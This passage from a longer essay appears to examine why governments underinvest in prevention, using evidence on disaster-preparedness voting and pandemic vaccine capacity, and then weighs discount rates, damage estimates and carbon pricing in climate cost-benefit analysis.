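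Governments exist partly to close gaps of this kind. Leigh argues that they fail to do so because prevention can have a high social return but a low political one. Voters have little reason to correct this. Someone who spends a month studying pandemic policy will cast a better-informed vote, but it will almost certainly not change the policy, so most people sensibly spend the month on something else. Leigh expects a tilt "toward rescue over resilience" as a result.

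### What American voters reward

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) tested that prediction on floods, storms, fires and earthquakes. Healy and Malhotra matched the results of the five American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, in more than 3,000 counties, with disaster damage and federal spending in the three years before each vote. They counted crop-loss payments and debris removal as relief, and flood control and emergency planning as preparedness. They compared each county with itself at other elections and allowed for national swings, so a county that always votes Republican or always floods doesn't distort the result.

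Relief spending won votes for the president's party, but preparedness spending had no detectable effect. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 a person, the party's vote share there rose by about 0.8 percentage points, or roughly $27,000 for each extra vote. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05bn a year on relief and $195m a year on preparedness.

Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar spent on preparedness nevertheless saves about $15 in future damage. They compared the damage in each county with its preparedness spending over the previous two four-year election cycles, and found that 1% more spending was associated with about 0.105% less damage. Nationally, 1% more spending cost $6.7m, while 0.105% of the damage in an average cycle was $49.4m, so each dollar prevented $7.37 of damage in one cycle. The benefit continues in later cycles but shrinks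 as flood walls wear out and interest reduces the value of distant savings. With 4% interest and 6% wear a year, the total is about $15.

Given the statistical uncertainty in the 0.105% figure alone, the saving in one cycle could plausibly be anywhere from about $1.60 to $13. The $15 is an average over projects that the government chose to fund, and if officials picked the best ones first, the next project would save less. But even a project a third as good as the average would save $5 for each dollar spent, so the government was probably spending too little by the standard of a cost-benefit analysis.

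The evidence doesn't really support the usual explanation, suggested by the paper's title, that voters are short-sighted. Voters ignored preparedness projects even when the government began and finished them within a single presidential term, and the results were similar when Healy and Malhotra looked only at spending in the year before the election. Instead, voters rewarded relief paid directly to a person or a business, but not relief spent on something shared, such as clearing a town's debris. Nearly all pandemic protection is shared, so making its benefits arrive sooner would not make it any more popular.

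### Voters who say they want prevention

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, think this research is wrong about the public. In large national surveys, they asked Americans directly about preventing disasters, including epidemics. A large majority wanted the government to spend more on prevention, even if it had to raise taxes or cut relief and other programmes. Respondents also said they would reward a candidate more for prevention than for relief. Many brought up prevention unprompted, in their own words. Support was strong before COVID-19, at its height and after public attention had moved on.

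Survey answers commit people to nothing, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. American states and towns sometimes hold public votes on spending, and proposals for disaster prevention passed about as often as others. This is useful evidence, although campaigners probably choose to hold such votes where they expect to win.

The two sets of findings are compatible if people approve of preparedness but rarely hear about it. Relief follows an event that is already in the news, whereas a new flood barrier or a store of vaccine ingredients rarely makes the front page. Politicians may also misread their voters. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a summary of research on American state legislators, reports that they typically think the public cares more about help after a disaster than about preparedness. A politician who believes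 this has no reason to advertise spending on preparedness, so voters are less likely to learn of it and reward it.

If voters don't value shared protection, politicians' incentive to neglect it will be very hard to change. If voters value it but don't notice it, a president could win votes just by talking about it. Researchers could find out fairly cheaply which explanation is right by sending voters in randomly chosen districts accurate information about local preparedness spending before an election and seeing whether the incumbent gained. Under either explanation, politicians will neglect preparedness until they expect to gain from it.

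### The expected loss from pandemics

Pandemics are the best case for examining the political view, because there is enough history to estimate the expected loss. Glennerster and colleagues started with a list of 476 epidemics since 1600, of which 271 have usable records of deaths and duration. They used the four centuries of data to estimate how much rarer severe epidemics are than mild ones, and the most recent 20 years, seven of which had a new epidemic, to estimate how often epidemics of any size now occur.

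The result is that a pandemic at least as severe as COVID-19 has a yearly chance of about 1%, or one in 105. This depends on COVID-19's death toll, which is still uncertain. The 1-in-105 figure corresponds to about 7.5 million deaths over three years. With 21 million deaths, the highest figure cited, the same formula gives a yearly chance of about one in 215.

They then added up the losses from deaths, lost output, and the future earnings that children lose when schools close. They valued each death at $1.3m, a worldwide figure far below the American one. The expected loss comes to about $427bn in the first year. They assumed it would grow by 1.6% a year as people become richer and discounted it at 4%, so all future losses are worth $427bn ÷ (0.04 − 0.016), or $17.8tn, today. A constant loss of $712bn a year would be worth the same. Deaths account for 73% of the loss.

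The discount rate matters as much here as elsewhere. At 2%, the constant loss rises to $2.1tn a year. The distribution of epidemic severity also has an extremely fat tail. It scores about 0.7 on the index that Anthoff and Tol used for climate damage, where a score below 1 means that there is no finite average. The average is finite here only because the number of people who can be infected is limited. Glennerster and colleagues cautiously capped severity at the highest credible estimate for the 1918 influenza, about 100 million deaths. When they raised the cap to the death of everyone alive, the expected loss roughly doubled, to $1.5tn a year. Weitzman's problem is manageable if the analysis counts only people now alive, but valuing future generations as well would make the expected loss much larger.

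### Factories that stand ready

After the detection of COVID-19, the world took about two years to make enough vaccine for 70% of its population. Scientists found vaccines that worked in only a small part of that time, and manufacturers needed most of it to increase production.

Glennerster and colleagues therefore propose building the factories in advance. Their programme would cost $60bn upfront and $5bn a year after that, and would provide spare capacity for 24 billion courses a year. A world of 8 billion people needs that much because most vaccine candidates fail and converting a production line from one candidate to another takes months. With this capacity, the world could vaccinate 70% of its people within six months of a new pandemic, about seven months sooner than without it.

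They compare the programme with what governments would probably do otherwise, which is to rush to build factories once a pandemic has begun. The comparison runs only until the next serious pandemic, so any later benefits are extra.

| | Factories built in advance | Factories built during the pandemic | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | $50bn | $15bn | $35bn |
| Expected benefit | $785bn | $246bn | $539bn |
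| Net benefit | $735bn | $231bn | $504bn |

The extra cost is modest because the owners could rent out the factories for routine vaccines between pandemics, and because building them in a crisis is expensive. The yearly chance of a pandemic would have to be 20 times lower before waiting to build them became the better choice.

The weakest assumption is probably that somebody would keep the factories in good order for decades. The US government had paid Emergent BioSolutions to keep a plant in Baltimore ready for an emergency, and in 2021 workers there spoiled about 15 million doses of COVID-19 vaccine. A realistic programme would have to pay for inspections and regular practice, and might still lose some capacity when it was needed. But the benefit is about 15 times the extra cost, so the programme could lose a good deal of capacity and still be worthwhile.

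In Shulman and Thornley's simpler calculation, cutting the yearly chance of another COVID-19 by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32bn a year to the United States. This assumes a loss of $16tn, an estimate that the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers published in October 2020. Nearly half of it was a forecast of output lost over the following decade, and the American economy recovered faster than they expected. But they assumed 625,000 deaths, and more than a million Americans died. If the true loss were only half as large, the cut would still be worth $16bn a year, over five times what the country spent on biosecurity in 2019.

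The 0.2 points deserve more scrutiny than the $16tn. If a pandemic like COVID-19 comes only once in 215 years, rather than once a century, the measures have to prevent more than two in five such pandemics to achieve the 0.2 points, which is a lot to expect of better laboratories and wastewater monitoring.

In *A Global Deal for Our Pandemic Age* (2021), the G20 High Level Independent Panel asked governments for a more modest sum of at least $15bn a year in extra international funding for five years, with similar investment afterwards. It wanted $10bn a year of this to go through a new fund. The G20 group of large economies had asked the panel, which consisted mainly of economists and financial experts, how to pay for pandemic protection. The panel justified its request on budgetary grounds, estimating that a major pandemic would cost government budgets alone 700 times the yearly sum, or about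 $10.5tn.

At that multiple, the $15bn pays for itself if it reduces the yearly chance of such a pandemic by about 0.14 percentage points, or 1 in 700. The panel also wanted countries to spend more at home. The cost of a pandemic was 300 times the two sums combined, so the whole plan needs a reduction of about 0.33 points. If these pandemics come once a century, the international money has to prevent about one in seven of them, and the whole plan one in three. Making a pandemic shorter or milder would also count as a benefit, as would saving lives, which the panel left out of this comparison.

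### Why waiting for other countries isn't the whole answer

Leigh and many other economists blame free-riding, in which each country hopes that others will pay for a global public good. Vaccine capacity is partly such a good, because a country with its own factories doesn't compete for scarce doses in a crisis, so prices fall and everyone else gains.

But Glennerster and colleagues calculate that the United States would gain $61bn, or $183 a person, by building capacity for its own population even if no other country did. Brazil would gain $15bn, or $70 a person. If the cost is proportional to population, the American share is only about $2.5bn up front and $0.2bn a year. So although free-riding can explain why countries build less capacity than would be best for the world, it can't easily explain why they build none. A country that expects the rest of the world to be unprepared should also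 expect a scramble for vaccines, which gives it more reason to build its own capacity.

The advantage of acting alone depends on a country serving its own people first, which most governments did in 2021. Free-riding is probably a much bigger obstacle for measures whose benefits spread more evenly, such as disease surveillance in poor countries.

### Budget windows and invisible success

Budget rules make the problem worse. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of proposed American laws, usually looks ten years ahead and counts money that enters or leaves the federal treasury. Its estimate for a vaccine factory would include every dollar spent but not the value of lives saved or months of school not missed, because those aren't federal revenue. A legislator who treats the estimate as a cost-benefit analysis, which it isn't meant to be, is comparing the full cost with a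 small part of the benefit.

Even so, a short horizon may be less of an obstacle than it appears. The vaccine model implies a yearly chance of about 1.5% of a pandemic at least half as severe as COVID-19, and a benefit of roughly $1.4tn from having factories ready when one comes. The expected benefit is about $21bn a year, or $85bn over four years, while the programme costs $80bn over the same period. So if the factories were ready at once, the programme would roughly break even within one presidential term and would not clearly fail a near-term test.

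The programme's average result is good, but a politician has to consider how it would look to voters within a single term. In about 94% of four-year terms no such pandemic would happen, and the factories would look like waste. In the other 6%, the factories would shorten the pandemic by months, but voters would not see the longer pandemic they had avoided. At least for vaccine capacity, this supports the view that politics is to blame rather than the near-term test.

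### What governments paid for after COVID-19

Governments did create the Pandemic Fund, hosted by the World Bank, to help lower-income countries detect and contain outbreaks. It started in 2022 with $1.4bn in pledges, compared with an estimated yearly funding gap of $10.5bn for those countries, as Devex reported at the time. Two years later the fund tried to raise at least $2bn more. The United States offered $667m and Germany $54m, according to Reuters' *Pandemic Fund by World Bank draws over $700 million from US, Germany* (2024). After a pledging event in Brazil, pledges toward that target stood at $982m, according to Devex's *Pandemic Fund secures nearly half of its $2 billion target*.

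By March 2026, the Pandemic Fund (2026) had awarded $1.4bn to 67 projects in 128 countries, and applicants had asked for more than six times the money available. The awards average about $0.4bn a year since the fund's launch, or 4% of what the G20 panel wanted such a fund to provide annually. The fund also counts $10.1bn from the countries it helps and from international partners. Some of that would probably have gone to the same purposes without the fund, but nobody can say how much.

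Older diseases attracted far more money. The Global Fund, which fights AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, had raised $11.4bn of an $18bn target by November 2025, and several large donors had yet to announce pledges. The American pledge fell from $6bn to $4.6bn, according to Health Policy Watch's *Global Fund Raises $11.4 Billion, Including $4.6 Billion From United States* (2025).

| Purpose | Amount sought | Amount raised or awarded |
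|---|---|---|
| New pandemic fund, as the G20 panel proposed it | $10bn a year | $1.4bn in grants from launch to March 2026 |
| Pandemic Fund, second fundraising round | at least $2bn | $982m after the Brazil event |
| Global Fund, 2025 round | $18bn over three years | $11.4bn by November 2025 |

Donors seem to prefer diseases that are killing people now, as Leigh would predict. They may also have good reasons, since treatments for malaria and HIV are cheap and their results are well known. Comparing spending during a pandemic with spending before the next one is more revealing. In the 2021 budget year, the United States gave the Global Fund $3.5bn for COVID-19 alone, according to KFF, an American health policy organisation. It later offered the Pandemic Fund less than a fifth of that.

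Countries also negotiated a treaty, the WHO Pandemic Agreement, which the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted in May 2025 after more than three years of talks. It is meant to improve surveillance and give poorer countries a share of vaccines and medicines in an emergency. It doesn't commit any country to a particular sum, and governments could not sign it until they had settled an annex on how countries share samples of dangerous pathogens and the vaccines that come from them. The United States took part from the start until January 2025, when President Trump ordered officials to stop negotiating and announced that the country was leaving the WHO, which it did a year later.

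The clearest cut came in August 2025, when the US Department of Health and Human Services announced that it was winding down 22 mRNA vaccine development projects worth nearly $500m. Manufacturers can redesign mRNA vaccines for a new virus faster than any other kind. Glennerster and colleagues had complained in 2023 that owners of mRNA production capacity were converting it to other uses.

### The reasons officials gave

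If the test were to blame, officials who refused or cut protection should have said that it cost more than it was worth. On the mRNA projects, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, instead claimed that the vaccines fail to protect effectively against infections such as COVID-19 and flu. That is a poor reading of the evidence, because the vaccines greatly reduced severe illness and death even when they didn't prevent infection. But his objection was to how well the vaccines work, and he did not argue that pandemic protection was too expensive. Three months earlier, his department had announced a programme to develop universal vaccines by an older method, at a reported cost of about $500m. In effect, it moved a similar sum from one kind of pandemic vaccine to another.

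President Trump's order to leave the WHO criticised the organisation's handling of COVID-19, its failure to reform and the political influence of its members. It also objected to "unfairly onerous payments", complaining that China paid much less. This is an argument about how to divide the bill, which the free-riding account predicts, and it does not address whether the protection is worth the total cost. American law similarly caps the US share of all contributions to the Global Fund at 33%, according to KFF, regardless of how much good an extra dollar would do.

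The Pandemic Fund clearly expects donors to worry about cost. In its June 2026 factsheet, it begins the case for contributing with the words "Pandemic preparedness is not a cost" and tries to persuade governments to call it an investment instead. But a fundraising leaflet is weak evidence of what donors think.

Governments usually don't explain why they under-invest. A government that never pledged money to the fund didn't have to give a reason, and a finance ministry may have rejected a proposal because of its cost in an unrecorded meeting. The public statements are therefore evidence against blaming the test for the American cuts, but we can learn little from them about why many other countries did nothing.

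A better argument that the test wasn't responsible is that the American requirement for a formal cost-benefit analysis applies to major regulations. Vaccine research and contributions to international funds are spending, which Congress can approve or refuse without any such analysis, so the test can't have blocked much of it. Shulman and Thornley could reply that the lack of a required analysis is exactly their complaint, and that Congress would spend more if it saw the figures. But Congress could have read several such analyses by 2023, including one that showed a large gain to the United States from acting alone.

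### Protection that did get funded

Politics doesn't always prevent preparation. The Pandemic Fund exists, and it quickly sent $129m to countries affected by mpox, though only after an outbreak had begun. The WHO's members also agreed in 2022 to raise their fixed dues in stages until these covered half of its core budget, and approved increases of 20% in 2023 and again in 2025. The G20 High Level Independent Panel had wanted the dues to cover two-thirds, up from a quarter. Governments therefore publicly moved part of the way towards what experts had recommended, even though most voters will never notice the benefits.

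The political view is therefore wrong if it claims that officials never pay for invisible benefits. The weaker claim that they pay much less than a cost-benefit analysis would justify fits the record well. But officials might also underspend because they don't know how much protection is worth, and we can't tell from the funding totals which explanation is right.

Researchers could make progress by studying individual proposals instead of totals. They could collect preparedness proposals that reached a budget office and record whether anyone had compared each proposal's costs with its benefits, which test they used, and whether it was funded. If proposals that passed a full test were funded no more often than the rest, politics would more likely be to blame. If they were funded much more often, while officials rejected others after counting only a few years of benefits, the choice of test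 would matter a great deal.

Fixed dues offer another way to test whether politics is to blame, since they change the politics of a payment without changing what it buys. The G20 panel wanted countries to agree their shares in advance so that protection would not depend on a fresh decision after each crisis. If, over the next decade, programmes with fixed contributions kept their funding while similar programmes that rely on voluntary pledges shrank, the difference would have to come from how often politicians can refuse to pay, because the costs and benefits would be much the same in both groups. However, the American departure from the WHO shows that a country can escape fixed dues by leaving.

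## Climate policy and the choice of discount rate and damage estimate

*Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024) uses the best-known economic model of climate change to calculate that the world should have charged about $50 for every tonne of carbon dioxide it emitted in 2020. It estimates that the policies in force were equivalent to an average price of about $6, so governments did far less than this cost-benefit analysis recommended. But many critics think $50 was itself much too low, because the model's discount rate was too high and its estimate of the damage too small.

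### How economists choose the rate

A loss of $1tn in 100 years is worth about $1.2bn today at a discount rate of 7%, $52bn at 3%, $138bn at 2% and $249bn at 1.4%. A government using 7% would refuse to spend $2bn now to prevent the loss, while one using 1.4% would spend $200bn.

Economists usually build the rate from a formula named after the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey:

discount rate = δ + η × g

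Here δ, or pure time preference, is the yearly rate at which people's well-being counts for less just because they live later, and g is the growth rate of consumption per person. The third term, η, is the measure of risk aversion from the dismal theorem. Here it also measures aversion to inequality, because an extra dollar is worth less to richer people. If consumption per person grows by 2% a year, people in a century will be about seven times as rich as today. With η at 1, an extra dollar for them counts as 14 cents, even if their well-being matters as much as ours.

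The economist Nicholas Stern, who reviewed climate policy for the British government in 2006, thought it wrong to care less about people because of when they are born. He set δ at 0.1% to allow for the small chance that humanity dies out. Nordhaus chose values that match what investors earn. He could argue that $1 invested at 4% would grow to about $50 in a century, so future people would rather inherit that investment than have the $1 spent on an emission cut worth $20 to them. This argument assumes that somebody invests the money and leaves it to them, but a government that saves money by not cutting emissions will probably spend most of it.

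Stern's values are also open to objection, because treating all generations equally may require people today to save an unacceptably large share of their income for descendants who will be much richer. *Climate economics support for the UN climate targets* (Hänsel, Drupp and colleagues, 2020) uses a survey of 173 experts whose median answers were 0.5% for δ and 1 for η. These are considerably closer to Stern's values than to Nordhaus's.

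Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, simplified the dispute to whether the world should give up 1% of its output now to prevent damage worth 5% of output in 100 years. The last column of the table gives the benefit per dollar spent. Weitzman calculated the first and last rows, and the middle two use his method with 2% growth.

| Whose values | δ | η | g | Discount rate | $1tn in 100 years | Benefit per $1 |
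|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $249bn | $4.50 |
| Median expert | 0.5% | 1 | 2% | 2.5% | $85bn | $3.00 |
| Nordhaus (2016 model) | 1.5% | 1.45 | 2% | 4.4% | $13bn | $0.50 |
| Weitzman's guess at the conventional view | 2% | 2 | 2% | 6% | $2.9bn | $0.10 |

People who agree on every fact about the climate may still disagree about whether the same purchase is excellent or very poor value.

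Weitzman thought Stern's rate was too low, but he also thought economists were much less sure of the right rate than they admitted. This uncertainty is itself a reason to use a fairly low rate for the distant future. An analyst who thinks 1.4% and 6% are equally likely should average the two present values, $249bn and $2.9bn, rather than the two rates. The average present value is $126bn, which corresponds to a rate of about 2.1%, whereas the average of the two rates is 3.7%.

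### How DICE balances abatement against damage

Nordhaus's model, DICE, treats the world as a single economy. Each year the economy loses some output to warming and spends some on cutting emissions (abatement), and people consume or invest the rest. The remaining emissions raise the temperature and so reduce later output. A computer searches for the path of emissions cuts with the highest total discounted well-being. On that path, the cost of cutting one more tonne always equals the discounted damage that tonne would do, which economists call the social cost of carbon.

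In the 2023 version of the model, warming of T°C causes damage of about 0.35 × T² percent of output, so 3°C costs 3.1% of output. Each further cut in emissions costs more than the last. Eliminating all emissions in 2020 would have cost about 11% of output, but eliminating half would have cost less than 2%. By 2050, the last tonne costs about $515 to eliminate, while a carbon price of $115 per tonne is enough to cut emissions by 39%. Cuts also get cheaper over time, which is one reason the optimal policy in the model starts gradually.

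| Policy | Warming by 2100 | Carbon price in 2050 | Gain over current policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 3.6°C | about $12 | none |
| Paris pledges, extended | about 3.1°C | $63 | $85tn |
| Best balance of cost and damage | 2.6°C | $115 | $120tn |
| Limit of 2°C | 2.0°C | $200 | $107tn |

The gains are the present value of extra consumption. On these figures, aiming for 2°C when the best target is 2.6°C would lose about $12tn, while staying with current policy would lose $120tn, ten times as much. Nordhaus's model gives very little reason to prefer current policy to the 2°C target, though opponents of the target often cite the model.

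Barrage and Nordhaus warn that these results are optimistic, because they assume that every country charges the same carbon price on all its emissions. If some countries did not take part, the others would have to make more expensive cuts to limit warming to the same level. A uniform price also leads emitters to make the cheapest cuts, which real subsidies and regulations often fail to do.

### Why the recommended warming fell

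The 2016 version of DICE recommended allowing 3.5°C of warming by 2100. The 2023 version nearly doubled the estimated damage, revised the carbon cycle, and let governments cut methane and other gases as well as carbon dioxide. The working paper, Barrage and Nordhaus (2023), also lowered δ from 1.5% to 1%, which brought the average discount rate for this century down from 4.2% to 3.9%. Together, these changes lowered the recommended warming by 0.9°C, while the method stayed the same.

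Hänsel and colleagues had already found a larger fall by updating the 2016 version one step at a time. Updating the climate science reduced the recommended warming to just below 3°C. They then replaced the old damage estimate of 2.1% of output at 3°C with a newer one of 6.7%, and made several smaller changes.

| Version of the 2016 model | Nordhaus's discounting | Median expert's discounting |
|---|---|---|
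| Original | 3.5°C | 2.4°C |
| With newer climate science and damage estimate | 2.2°C | 1.7°C |
| Also with lower emissions of other gases | 2.0°C | 1.5°C |
| Also with earlier carbon removal and limits on the speed of cuts | 2.0°C | 1.4°C |

About three-quarters of the 173 experts gave discounting values that would make it best to stay below 2°C. The most questionable step is probably the treatment of other gases. Hänsel and colleagues took those emissions from a scenario with strong climate policy, but the 2016 model can't include the cost of reducing them, so the analysis treats 0.2°C of cooling as free. Even without that step, the recommended warming is 2.2°C with Nordhaus's discounting, so his discount rate alone can't account for the original 3.5°C.

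Glanemann and colleagues (2020), in *Paris Climate Agreement passes the cost-benefit test*, also found the Paris target worthwhile when they put a higher damage estimate into the 2013 version. *On the optimality of 2°C targets and a decomposition of uncertainty* (2021) finds 2°C about right with medium abatement costs and a low discount rate, but the optimal target ranges from 1.1°C to 3.5°C when those two inputs vary.

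The time horizon also matters. *Approximate calculations of the net economic impact of global warming mitigation targets* (2020) calculates which temperature limit gives the highest output per person up to a chosen date. With DICE's standard damage estimate and no discounting, a 2°C limit is best only if the analyst counts benefits beyond 2160. A near-term test, which counts only the next few years, would therefore reject almost any serious climate policy, however much its user cared about future people.

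### How much damage warming does

The damage estimate is at least as hard to defend as the discount rate. Barrage and Nordhaus built their estimate of a 3.1% loss of output at 3°C of warming from three parts. They took 1.6% from published studies, added 1% based on research on tipping points, and added another 0.5% on their own judgement for effects that the published studies mostly omit, such as extreme weather, social unrest and the loss of species. They also caution that their formula isn't suitable for warming above 4°C.

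In most versions of DICE, warming destroys part of each year's output but hardly affects growth. New Rambler Review's *Gambling on the Climate*, an otherwise admiring review of a book by Nordhaus, shows how much the model's results depend on this assumption. If 5% of the damage reduced productivity instead of output, the modelled economy would start shrinking within 200 years and eventually fall close to subsistence. Nobody knows whether 5% is realistic, but the assumption of zero also lacks good evidence.

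Another assumption is that money can make up for the harm. In *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Uncertain Discounting*, Weitzman (2011) considers 4°C of warming 150 years from now, in a world whose consumption grows by 2% a year. If richer people can easily make up for most of the harm, for instance by buying more air conditioning, people today should give up 0.4% of their consumption to prevent the warming. If the harm is mostly to health and wildlife, they should give up 7.5%. Both figures are based on the same loss from 2°C of warming in today's economy and on a δ of zero.

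Economists have tried to replace such assumptions with statistics about past weather and growth, but the most prominent attempt contained a serious error. In a 2024 *Nature* study of about 1,600 regions over four decades, Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) projected that climate change would reduce world output by 62% by 2100. Other researchers then found that faulty data from Uzbekistan for 1995–1999 had distorted the result. Without Uzbekistan, the projected loss was 23%, according to Woodward and Ballard (2025), in *Climate Change Study Predicting Dire Economic Damage Is Retracted*.

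Kotz and colleagues retracted the study in December 2025 and planned to submit a new version for peer review (PIK, *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change*, 2025). The retraction note, which the conservative website Legal Insurrection (2025) quotes, corrects the range for damage by mid-century from 11–29% to 6–31%. In a PIK (2025) statement, Kotz and colleagues broadly accepted the criticisms but maintained that the damage would exceed the cost of ambitious climate policy.

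The retraction embarrassed institutions that had used the study. According to EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken*, a network of central banks had only recently based its climate scenarios on it. The models described above don't depend on the study, since their damage estimates are older. Their estimates are also much lower. DICE projects damage of 4.4% for 2100 under current policy, while the study's estimate was still 23% without Uzbekistan. A few bad observations can easily change such estimates, which is a good reason not to rely on any single one.

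### Choosing the temperature first

Stern and Joseph Stiglitz, a Nobel laureate in economics, think governments should stop trying to calculate the ideal amount of warming. They argue that the models handle extreme risks badly and that the social cost of carbon varies too much to guide policy. In their view, governments should choose a temperature limit based on scientific evidence about the dangers, then look for the cheapest way to stay within it. Analysts would still have to estimate the cost of solar power or electric cars, but not the cost of damage from a flood in 2150.

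Economists can run DICE this way too. *The social costs of aviation CO2 and contrail cirrus* (2025), for example, fixes a temperature target and uses the model to find the cheapest path to it.

Britain has used a version of this approach since 2009, when it stopped basing its carbon values on estimates of the damage from emissions. Parliament has set a legal target of net zero emissions by 2050, and officials estimate the carbon price needed to meet it. Their 2021 guidance gave a central value of £241 a tonne for 2020, within a range of £120 to £361, and a central value of £378 for 2050. If a railway would cut emissions by a million tonnes in 2030, when the central value is £280 a tonne, its cost-benefit analysis includes a benefit of £280m.

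If Britain bore 3% of the world's climate damage and counted only its own share, the $66 in damage that Barrage and Nordhaus estimate for a tonne emitted in 2020 under current policy would shrink to about $2. A target that Britain adopts as its part of a worldwide effort avoids this problem.

However, someone still has to choose the target, which is hard to do sensibly without considering the cost. In DICE, the social cost of carbon under a strict limit of 1.5°C is more than $3,500 a tonne, because emissions would have to fall almost to zero within five years. Barrage and Nordhaus regard this as infeasible. The British approach can also lead a country to spend more on avoiding a tonne of emissions than the damage that tonne would cause. At 2020 exchange rates, £241 was roughly $310, well above most estimates of the social cost of carbon.

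The two approaches recommend fairly similar carbon prices for the near future. A commission led by Stern and Stiglitz estimated in 2017 that meeting the Paris targets would require a carbon price of $40 to $80 by 2020 and $50 to $100 by 2030. Under the best policy in DICE, the price starts at about $50 in 2020 and reaches $59 in 2025. Both are many times the actual average carbon price.

### The American price of carbon

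American agencies use the social cost of carbon to value the emissions that a regulation would prevent. The first Trump administration counted only damage within the United States, at discount rates of 3% and 7%, and got values of $1 to $7 a tonne. The Biden administration went back to counting worldwide damage and used an interim value of $51. Rennert and colleagues (2022), in *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2*, then estimated $185 at a 2% discount rate, with a range of $44 to $413. In late 2023 the EPA adopted a value of about $190.

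Nearly all the difference between $190 and Nordhaus's figures comes from the discount rate. When Barrage and Nordhaus fix the rate at 2%, DICE gives $176 a tonne, compared with $485 at 1%, $87 at 3% and $32 at 5%. Tripling the damage estimate has a smaller effect, raising the figure from $50 to $124.

In January 2025, President Trump withdrew the government's estimates of the social cost of carbon and disbanded the group that produced them. In May, OIRA told agencies to leave that cost out of their analyses unless a law clearly required it. In February 2026, the EPA rescinded the endangerment finding, its 2009 conclusion that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. The finding was the legal basis for limits on greenhouse gas emissions from vehicles, which the EPA repealed at the same time.

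One of its arguments was that regulating vehicles would be futile because it would hardly affect the world's temperature. The EPA had estimated that its 2024 standards for cars would prevent about 7bn tonnes of emissions by 2055. On the IPCC's central estimate of warming per tonne, that would avoid about 0.003°C of warming, which is too little to measure. But it would also avoid damage of roughly $350bn at $50 a tonne, or $1.3tn at $190. Applied to each source of emissions in turn, the futility argument would exempt them all, just as the de minimis rule would exempt every small danger.

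The EPA claimed that repealing the vehicle limits would save Americans more than $1.3tn, largely through cheaper cars. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* (2026) estimates that repealing the standards for cars and power plants will cause about $780bn of harm through ordinary air pollution, in addition to the lost climate benefits. These totals cover different rules, so comparing them doesn't show whether the repeal was worthwhile. But air pollution harms Americans within years, so a high discount rate or a refusal to count harm to foreigners doesn't justify leaving it out.

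States, cities and environmental groups have challenged the decision in the federal appeals court in Washington. In July 2026, they asked the court to pause the case because the EPA had replaced its futility analysis between the proposal and the final rule, according to Menton's *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), a blog post by a supporter of the repeal. By mid-August, the court had still not scheduled the main arguments, according to Watts Up With That?'s *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), which criticized the delay.

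### Whether the money would do more good elsewhere

In October 2025, shortly before the UN climate summit in Brazil, Bill Gates published a memo urging governments and donors to judge climate spending by how much it improves people's lives. He wrote that climate change was a serious problem but would not end civilisation, and that temperature was a poor measure of progress. He argued that poor countries gain more from better health and farming, which also protect them against warming. He still wanted heavy investment in clean technology to make it as cheap as the alternatives.

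The Danish political scientist Bjørn Lomborg has made a similar argument for over 20 years. His organisation, the Copenhagen Consensus Center, asks economists to rank ways of helping the world by benefit per dollar. In 2004, its panel put HIV prevention first and three climate proposals last. In a 2023 book, Lomborg recommended 12 programmes, such as treating tuberculosis and improving childbirth care, which together would cost about $35bn and save 4.2 million lives a year. That is roughly $8,000 per life saved, which few climate policies could match.

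Critics of Gates's memo, including the climate scientist Michael Mann, replied that climate change is one of the main threats to the health and income of poor people. The economist Jeffrey Sachs rejected the idea that the world must choose between fighting poverty and cutting emissions. He had made a related objection to the 2004 ranking, arguing that its panel's notional budget of only $50bn favoured small projects over large ones. Stiglitz criticised Lomborg for underestimating the damage from warming and neglecting the risk of much worse outcomes.

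A donor with a fixed aid budget has to choose between malaria nets and solar panels, and Gates and Lomborg are probably right that the nets will often save more lives. But a carbon price doesn't use up an aid budget. At $50 a tonne on about 37bn tonnes a year, it would initially raise about $1.9tn, more than 50 times the cost of Lomborg's programmes. Consumers would bear that cost, but governments could return most of the money to them and still pay for the programmes.

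Neither Nordhaus nor Lomborg defends current policy. Lomborg relies heavily on Nordhaus's model and supports a modest, rising carbon tax, along with much more research into clean energy. His argument is a good reason to doubt very expensive targets, but it does not justify an average carbon price of $6.

### How much of the gap the test explains

Suppose the benchmark is a cost-benefit analysis at a 2% discount rate, which gives a carbon price of about $190 and makes a 2°C limit worthwhile. Actual policy amounts to a carbon price of $6 and leads to 3.6°C of warming, while Nordhaus's more cautious inputs give $50 and 2.6°C. Measured by price, only about a quarter of the shortfall lies between actual policy and Nordhaus's model, and the rest comes from his more cautious inputs. Measured by warming, over 60% lies between actual policy and his model. The two measures differ because a low carbon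 price is enough to bring about the cheapest emissions cuts.

The critics are therefore right that conventional inputs made the recommended policy much weaker. But governments didn't follow even the weaker advice. A discount rate of 5% would still have justified a price of $32, more than five times the actual one. Hänsel and colleagues note that most governments ignored Nordhaus's call for a price of around $50, and that many subsidised carbon instead. Governments that ignored $50 seem unlikely to have adopted $190 if economists had chosen a lower discount rate.

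The models may have done some harm indirectly. For years, most economists recommended modest emissions cuts at first and larger ones later, and politicians who wanted to delay could quote the first half of that advice. It is hard to say how much this mattered, because those politicians had plenty of other arguments.

A test that counts only domestic damage fits actual prices much better. A country that bore 10% of the world's damage and counted only its own share would value a tonne at $6.60, very close to the actual average. But governments that made no calculation and hoped others would cut emissions first would set much the same price. Countries might therefore have set similar prices even without official guidance to count only domestic damage.

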